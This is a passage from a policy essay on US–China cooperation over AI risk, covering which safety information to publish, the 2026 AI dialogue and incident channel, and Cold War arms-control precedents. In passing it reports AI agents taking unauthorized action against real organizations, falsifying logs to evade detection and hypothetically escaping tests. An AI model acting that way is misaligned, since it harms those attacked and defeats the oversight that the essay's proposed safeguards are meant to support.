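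These cases don't suggest that the word "security" removes loss of control from the agenda. Britain did drop bias from its agenda, but the security framing may not have been the only reason. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's announcement closely resembled calls that week for governments to be less risk-averse about AI. Trump's officials disliked work on bias for reasons that had little to do with China.

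### When secrecy is a safety measure

Defenders of secrecy reply that some information is dangerous in anyone's hands. If a thief copies the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, the developer can't get them back, and the thief can remove the safeguards. Publishing a working attack can also help criminals before anyone has fixed the weakness. Keeping this information secret protects people in China as well as Americans.

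But this argument applies to some kinds of information much more than others.

| Information | What publication offers | What publication risks | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a dangerous model | Anyone can examine the model | Anyone can misuse it, permanently | Keep secret, but give trusted testers access |
| Evaluation results | The public and other governments learn what a model can do | Details may serve as instructions | Publish findings and withhold dangerous details |
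| Incident reports | Other developers can avoid the same failure | Attackers may learn of an unrepaired weakness | Publish quickly and add details after repairs |
| Safety methods | Others can check, use and improve them | Attackers may learn to evade a particular safeguard | Publish methods and withhold exact settings |

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. Biden and Trump both promised to help companies protect their models from foreign spies. NSPM-11 offers willing companies intelligence about threats, help with vetting staff, and help against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Safeguards built into published weights may not last. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models worked, but that further training might undo the effect. It also tested whether AI agents could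 rebuild restricted biological tools from limited published information. If they can, developers who restrict such a tool may have to withhold parts of the research paper too.

The evidence on secrecy around evaluation results is more mixed. A year before it was renamed, AISI already kept its methods confidential and planned to publish only some of its results. One reason was that a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass, though a tester can keep the questions secret and still publish the score.

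Test scores can also affect a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that learns its rival is close takes fewer precautions. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best openly available models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier models in cyberattack skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Classifying such scores would hide little, however, because anyone can download the open models and test them.

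The case for publishing incident reports is strong, because a government that knows how AI systems malfunction is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of its own cyber tests. The institute published the report even though it works closely with Britain's defence and intelligence agencies and had good reason to be embarrassed.

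Safety methods carry the least risk, although some research on safeguards is also research on attacks. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for defeating the best-defended AI systems. Computer security researchers have long reported such findings to the product's maker first and published them after the maker has had time to respond. AISI has studied how far this practice can work for AI. Reporting to the maker does not settle how much of this knowledge rivals can safely share with each other.

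By this standard, the US government went too far in June 2026. Officials blocked publication of CAISI's assessments entirely, including the general findings that outside scientists and other governments could have used. They could instead have asked CAISI to remove working attacks and dangerous biological details.

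## Whether US–China cooperation on AI risk has been foreclosed

While Washington was withholding its test results, it was arranging to discuss the dangers of AI with Beijing. The critics' fourth premise is that the rival framing forecloses such cooperation. The events of 2026 have disproved this premise if it means that two governments that treat AI as a contest can't cooperate on its dangers at all. A weaker version, that the framing limits how much they can agree on, is harder to test.

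### From Bletchley to Beijing

In November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they made no specific commitments. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China two weeks earlier.

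President Biden and President Xi met near San Francisco later that month and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president. On the day of the talks, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and computer chips.

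The clearest result of this period came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little change from them, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and they set up no way to check compliance. It was still the first limit on AI that the two presidents had accepted together.

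Cooperation then stalled. At a Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the new Trump administration refused to. By May 2026, little had followed the nuclear statement, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

That month Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim of the talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a reason based on shared danger. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the news agency AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere,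 TAG24 reported.

In practice, the AI talks stayed close to the trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the first session took place in the United States in September alongside trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, continue the dialogue and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while his officials discussed them.

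Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry called them the China–US AI Dialogue.

### Ten days in November

Bessent said in his speech of 10 November that the American plan for the next round was for the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times.

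Five days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control office, announced new limits on China's access to AI chips. BIS (2026) said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent's department had therefore helped write restrictions on China while he was preparing to negotiate with it.

A Chinese company that can't buy the best American chips can still rent them from a data centre in another country. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold in an official unit of chip performance, which works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model.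 That is low compared with the largest AI data centres, which have hundreds of thousands of chips.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared buyers there would pass them on. In the same rule, it formally cancelled a broader Biden-era system of chip controls that it had already decided not to enforce.

The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the meeting. He called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

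Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's account of his meeting with Xi doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

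Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go much further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither government included it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments haven't explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. These details matter a great deal because a commander who approves a hundred machine-chosen targets in a minute is still involved in some sense.

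Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a significant change, but Trump gave no details or dates. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference.

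United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. None of the agreements announced by then committed either country to slow down, limit the size of its models or delay a release. Xi did not ask for such a commitment in his published remarks in Shenzhen.

### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to build. Like the hotline between Washington and Moscow, it would let one government warn the other before a misunderstanding became a crisis. It should solve a problem described by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion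 wasn't deliberate.

If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American laboratory and started probing a Chinese power company's computers, several things would have to go right for a warning to reach Beijing in time.

The laboratory would have to notice the escape and tell the US government. Noticing may be difficult. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, but this requirement may not cover a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally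 within 15 days, which would be far too slow for an escaped agent.

American companies have made some voluntary promises that could help. On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed an AI accord with the Trump administration, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to announce a process for making sure models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Such monitoring might catch an escape, but the milestones the White House announced don't require companies to report one to the government.

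American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to mention to China. The experts VOA interviewed had different kinds of incident in mind.

| Kind of incident | Who raised it | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Paul Triolo | Many warnings, some of them trivial or embarrassing |
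| Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | The warning may come after the harm |
| An effect on nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure | Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Leaders need to know quickly, before anyone has established the facts |

A low threshold for warnings could help build trust. A government that had received twenty honest warnings about small accidents would have more reason to believe one about a large accident. If the United States first used the channel when a power station failed, Chinese officials might take its message for a cover story.

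The people at each end of the channel would also need technical knowledge. A diplomat could tell Beijing that something had gone wrong, but the power company's engineers would need to know which addresses the agent was using and how to block it. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions.

Those details could be sensitive. To explain how the agent broke in, the Americans might have to reveal an unpatched flaw in software that American power companies also use, and Chinese intelligence could exploit it. Without that detail, the warning might be useless. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival will depend on how the governments protect such information.

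In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed other points to settle, including how quickly a government must send a warning and what happens if it doesn't. Members of the Chinese negotiating team told the account that time was very short in September, so the two sides planned to discuss specific issues in November. They would also need an agreed definition of a serious loss of control, which Liu Chong's common vocabulary is meant to provide.

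Even a good channel would help only after something had gone wrong. Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

### What rivals can share

Officials who want to cooperate on AI risk have to decide which safety research they can discuss with a rival without endangering their own country. Ben Bucknall, Scott Singer and colleagues studied this in their 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable for cooperation.

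A protocol for handling an escaped AI agent is a low-risk example of cooperation. It might specify who has the authority to shut the agent down, which records the laboratory must keep and whom it should call. Adopting the protocol wouldn't help a Chinese laboratory build a more powerful model, but it would make Americans safer if one of the laboratory's agents escaped.

Jointly testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would be much riskier. A good test needs difficult questions, expert knowledge of the steps involved and techniques for drawing out everything the model can do. All of these could help a weapons programme, and each government would learn from the results what the other's model could do.

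The exchange on testing that Bessent proposed could fall on either side of this line. American and Chinese officials could compare how long they test a model, whether outsiders take part, and who can stop a release, without sharing any test questions.

Verification research is especially valuable because distrust is such an obstacle to mutual restraint. Scientists from both countries might, for example, work on a way to prove that a data centre hasn't trained a model above an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model. Installing equipment in a rival's data centres would create opportunities for spying, but the scientists could do much of the research before anyone installed anything or their governments agreed to any limit. Cooperation that looks modest now could therefore make a stricter agreement possible later.

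### Why the talks happened

The critics could answer that the talks took place despite the rival framing because other forces outweighed it. Several forces could have done so.

Xi and Trump get on well. Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by meeting Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and Trump told him they would never have a problem while they were both in charge. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing is cultivating Trump because it knows divisions within his administration are driving the chip restrictions. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), also infers a split from the BIS announcement that other departments had written the rule. AI talks may be partly a way for Xi to stay close to Trump.

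Trade gives both governments another reason to keep talking about AI. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and United Daily News reports that they are preparing the AI dialogue through the channels they use for trade negotiations. Either side might therefore hesitate to walk out of the AI talks because that could damage the trade talks. But if they had wanted only goodwill, they could have chosen an easier subject. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI.

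The AI incidents of 2026 probably explain the subject better. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, two months after Trump and Xi had agreed to talk, so it can't have started the dialogue. Anthropic's Mythos model could have contributed, since by May the company was already withholding it from the public for fear that hackers would exploit it. The incident channel came after the Hugging Face attack and is meant for attacks of that kind. Trump's announcement of joint guardrails followed a growing number of technology outages at home, which KJZZ reports had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

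American confidence may have helped too. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. This fits the argument Anthropic and Bessent make about bargaining strength. It is also a problem for the critics, because a president who sees AI as a race may find it easier to talk if he thinks he is winning. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

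Under each of these explanations, Washington and Beijing can still see each other as rivals. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appears to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That accurately describes what Bessent's department did in November.

Some of these forces could weaken quickly. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more confrontational period after the new Congress meets in January, because Democrats want stricter controls on chips. Cooperation that depends on two men's friendship and a temporary truce might not survive that period.

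### Is there a ceiling?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most US–China relations allow. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

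The agreements so far fit his view. The governments have promised to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of weapons, and none of these promises would do much to weaken either country's position in AI. They haven't agreed to anything that would require a laboratory to delay its work.

There is also direct evidence that the rival framing affected the American position. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He may have had other motives, such as pleasing the AI industry, but he cited the race as his reason for resisting the sort of measure cooperation would need.

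This doesn't prove that the framing determines how far cooperation can go. McGuire's explanation is about how close the competition is, and two closely matched countries might refuse to slow down whatever words their leaders used. The talks are also at an early stage, and officials who haven't yet agreed on what counts as an incident could hardly have negotiated a limit on training, even if they trusted each other.

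Comparing Biden and Trump doesn't settle the matter either. Biden's main order on AI focused on risk and regulation, whereas Trump talks constantly about winning, yet the US and China agreed on more practical steps under Trump. If framing were the main influence, they would probably have agreed on more under Biden. But AI was much less capable in 2024, and no lab's agents had spent days attacking another company. Biden might have achieved more if such an attack had happened during his term.

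Any limit on cooperation can apparently shift. Between September and November, Trump went from resisting new guardrails to announcing joint ones, while describing AI as a race throughout. The content of the guardrails will matter more than the announcement. If they only repeat that humans should stay in control, McGuire's estimate will look about right. If they require American and Chinese companies to finish the same tests before releasing a model, both governments will have accepted some delay for safety, which the critics say the rival framing prevents.

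## Cold War cases in which security reasoning reduced superpower risk

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to avoid disaster while still trying to beat each other. Brundage and Werner cite this record to argue that hostile states can cooperate on AI safety. Most of it is risk reduction, meaning agreements or practices that make accidents, misreading or escalation less likely without ending the rivalry.

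### Cooperating with an enemy for one's own safety

In the 1950s, people who wanted to limit weapons usually wanted to abolish them. Both superpowers published plans for complete disarmament but deliberately ordered the steps in ways the other side would dislike, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). Military planners didn't see disarmament as part of their job. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that an American who claimed to share interests with the Soviet Union could seem "soft on Communism".

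In the summer of 1960, a group of scholars met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find another approach. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin summed up the group's thinking in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that even enemies share three military aims: to avoid a war neither wants, to make the arms competition cheaper and less dangerous, and to limit the violence if war breaks out.

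These Cold War strategists worried most about a war that neither side wanted. Suppose two countries keep their bombers in the open at a few airfields, so that whoever attacks first destroys most of the other's force. To use invented numbers, say that a country loses 40 if it strikes first, 100 if its enemy does, and nothing if neither does. It should then strike first whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent, even if it would much rather have peace. Its enemy can make the same calculation, and each has a reason to strike because the other does. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

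If both countries put their weapons in submarines, where a first strike can't reach them, starting the war means a loss of 95 instead of 40. A country should then wait unless it is at least 95 per cent sure of an attack. Each country is safer when its enemy's weapons are hard to destroy, because an enemy that can safely wait is less likely to panic.

Schelling and Halperin treated cooperation with an enemy as part of military planning. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960) described measures against surprise attack as compatible with a national military policy, "not a renunciation of it". He and Halperin thought that arms control and military strategy should have substantially the same aims. Under their approach, hostile governments can keep an agreement because each is safer with it than without it, and each expects the other to keep it for the same reason.

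Jervis identifies a weakness in this theory, which treats the two sides as interchangeable. If one side is bent on conquest, the other may be safer when the aggressor's weapons are easy to destroy. Some cooperation is still possible, as when the enemies in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield in Europe. But there is less scope for it, and people who favour the rival framing of AI usually believe that China is such an aggressor.

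### The hotline, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which reflected Moscow's intentions (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*).

A direct line between Washington and Moscow was proposed as early as 1958, and a presidential task force recommended it in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved until the Cuban missile crisis overcame their objections, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. In December 1962 the American delegation at the Geneva disarmament conference submitted a paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The Soviet Union surprised Washington by accepting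 the idea the following April, and diplomats signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. Kennedy argued at home that a line would prevent dangerous delays and misreadings in a crisis.

The agreement required only that each government keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The first version was a teletype, which printed text, so the leaders never had to interpret each other's tone of voice. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step".

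The hotline got its first serious test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the superpowers backed opposite sides and exchanged 20 messages on it. The United States used it to keep Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. But when Israel kept advancing in Syria, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action, and President Johnson responded by sending the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse here. In 1971, during the India–Pakistan war, Henry Kissinger sent a message on it to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

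The governments evidently still found the line useful, since they modernized it three times. But such a line carries only what leaders choose to send, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing are now building could fail the same way.

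### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the historian David Winkler attributes these encounters to the Soviet navy's rapid growth after the Cuban crisis and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together. A frightened captain might open fire, and the ships on both sides could carry nuclear weapons.

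The United States proposed talks on preventing incidents at sea in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Delegations led by naval officers and officials met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who had built up the Soviet fleet, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during President Nixon's visit to Moscow. Officers could defend it at home as protection for their own crews. An account from the Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the agreement to a "cold-eyed assessment" that one unexpected incident could lead to a global war.

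The agreement regulates how ships behave but does not limit their number or armament. Captains must take steps to avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations and stay at a safe distance from ships they are spying on. They may not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Any captain can see whether a nearby ship is obeying these rules.

Warner later wrote that the agreement had greatly reduced the number of incidents (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). He was judging his own work, but John Lehman, who ran the navy under President Reagan and disliked concessions to Moscow, gave him some support. Lehman said that when a kind of harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". Winkler also quotes him as saying that the Americans changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers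 after the Soviets complained. Naval officers ran these meetings, so the people discussing a dangerous manoeuvre had often performed it themselves.

Incidents continued at a lower level. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review Incidents at Sea*, notes that Winkler lists more than 300 since 1972 involving the United States and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies. The United States and China signed their own maritime agreement in 1998, but it set up consultations without comparable rules for manoeuvring ships and aircraft. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died.

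### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. By 1960 the United States had placed many weapons at bases in allied countries, some of them poorly guarded. A thief, a rebellious officer or an ally in a panic might have used one without the president's permission. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe, on the grounds that only the president should be able to start a nuclear war. Some commanders objected that a lock might fail to open when they needed the weapon.

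An unauthorized Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so officials wanted Moscow to have locks too. They shared the idea without negotiating an agreement. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described it publicly at an arms control conference in Michigan. Singer and colleagues write that the United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

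The effect of American hints on Soviet nuclear controls is hard to measure. Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authorization, and the Soviet Union did develop strict controls over its arsenal. But Soviet leaders distrusted their own generals and would probably have wanted such controls anyway.

### Renouncing biological weapons

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His reasons were mostly about American advantage. Germ weapons were unpredictable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons were also fairly cheap, so their spread to many countries would weaken those that could afford nuclear arsenals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured giving it up, as had Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist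 who knew Kissinger and had argued for it.

Nixon asked for nothing in return. Diplomats in Geneva were already discussing a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the treaty cover chemical weapons as well. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

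The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

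Nixon's decision still made sense because it did not depend on Soviet honesty. But the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the most important rival. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections neither side could have proved that it was complying.

### The Nunn–Lugar programme, 1991

When the Soviet Union began to break apart, it had nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons, spread across several republics. In August 1991 plotters held President Mikhail Gorbachev prisoner for three days, and it was unclear who controlled the launch codes. US Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow soon afterwards and came home worried that the weapons might fall into the wrong hands.

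Senator Sam Nunn's first proposal, to spend defence money on aid to the Soviet Union, failed because it looked like charity. He then joined Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, in proposing to spend up to $400 million of the Pentagon's budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Destroying a missile cost far less than defending against it. The Senate passed this version by 86 votes to 8.

American officials then negotiated with each successor state over what to dismantle and how to check the work. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the warheads on their soil to Russia. By 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 long-range missiles. Arms treaties already required many of these cuts, so the programme can't be credited with all of them. But the successor states could hardly have afforded to make them as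 quickly or safely alone. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security the following year, after its annexation of Crimea.

### Why some safety technology is easier to share

The locks spread through public remarks, while Nunn–Lugar required Americans to visit some of the most secret places in Russia. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains the difference in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology. According to Hatz's summary, Ding finds that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

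Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block a weapon, and that the Americans thought it worth having, they could design their own. By contrast, a system for tracking plutonium through a large factory requires specialists to know the layout of the buildings, where the material tends to build up in pipes and how the guards behave at night. They learn much of this by working side by side, which exposes secrets on both sides and so requires trust that usually takes years to build.

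American and Soviet weapons scientists had begun working together before the Soviet collapse. In 1988 they measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Singer and colleagues credit with helping later arms control agreements. When Russia needed help in the 1990s, some scientists from the two countries already knew each other.

Ding reports that the United States was more cautious towards China. By the 1990s American locks had become much more complex, and explaining how they worked could have revealed something about the warheads around them. Washington declined to share the locks when China showed interest. Cooperation on less sensitive matters went further. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power, safety and security that was "eager to learn".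 American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange on protecting nuclear material in the mid-1990s, but it ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

The United States and China later opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official work there, though NTI held an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026. The critics can fairly cite this as a case of rivalry blocking work on a shared danger. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) advises officials to make the most of opportunities to cooperate with Russia and China on nuclear risk, which it expects to be rare.

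### The conditions behind the agreements

Scholars and practitioners often suggest five conditions that make risk reduction possible. The five cases met them unevenly.

| Case | Frightening event | Both sides vulnerable | Compliance easy to observe | Support from the armed forces | Contact between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Cuban missile crisis | Yes | Yes | Only after the crisis | Little needed |
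| Incidents at Sea | Collisions | Yes | Yes | Strong | Annual naval meetings |
| Nuclear locks | No single event | Yes | No | Divided | Mostly public hints |
| Biological weapons | No single event | Yes | No | US chiefs opposed | Limited |
| Nunn–Lugar | Coup of 1991 | Yes | Mostly | Mixed at first | Close |

The hotline is the clearest example of a near miss leading the superpowers to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union held a conference on surprise attack in 1958 that achieved nothing, and American officials turned down the hotline in 1961. The two governments agreed to it in 1963, although their rivalry was no milder, after they had seen in the Cuban missile crisis how a war might start by mistake.

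Vulnerability mattered more than equal strength. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet a few Soviet missiles could still have destroyed American cities. By 1991 the danger came from the Soviet Union's weakness as it fell apart.

The clearest difference between the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which worked, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which Moscow broke, is that compliance with the first was easy to observe. A captain could see a ship cutting across his bow, but nobody in Washington could see inside Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Locks on nuclear weapons didn't need inspection because a leader who left his own weapons unlocked would mainly have endangered himself. Five well-known cases can't prove a general rule, especially since people remember successes better than failed talks.

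### The arsenals kept growing

A critic could object that these measures came late and changed little. The hotline opened 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, when nuclear rivalry had already produced the missile gap and a crisis that nearly ended in war. The race then continued for decades, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. Jervis adds that arms control made its greatest progress when Gorbachev was changing the Soviet system, which suggests that domestic reform achieved more than agreements between enemies.

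Defenders can reply that risk reduction never aimed to end the race. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article, admitted that arms control might not even reduce the level of armament. The purpose of arms control was to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. By that standard, a hotline that prevents one misunderstanding is a success even if both sides build thousands more missiles. Jervis's point is strongest for Nunn–Lugar and weakest for the hotline and the naval agreement, which the superpowers signed long before Gorbachev came to power.

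This reply holds for nuclear weapons but only partly for AI. A missile in a silo is dangerous mainly if someone launches it, so governments could reduce the danger of an accidental launch while they kept building missiles. With AI, the accident that many researchers fear most could happen while a laboratory is developing or testing a more powerful system. A hotline could help contain the damage, but it wouldn't make the next system easier to control. If loss of control is the main danger, much of the risk comes from the speed of the race, and an agreement that doesn't slow the race won't reduce that part of the risk.

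### How AI compares

The AI incidents of 2026 have frightened officials, but none has been comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, and the United States and China never came close to war over it. They still agreed on an incident channel within about two months of OpenAI's discovery of the attack, whereas Washington and Moscow took eight months after the missile crisis to agree on the hotline. But agreeing on a channel is easier than running one, and leaders who haven't felt personally in danger may be less willing to accept limits that require them to give something up.

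Mutual vulnerability is also less clear with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Both countries depend on computer networks that an AI agent could damage, but their leaders may disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy them. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a harsher basis for restraint, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. This would deliberately create mutual vulnerability, but a country that feared sabotage might also hide its projects or rush to finish them.

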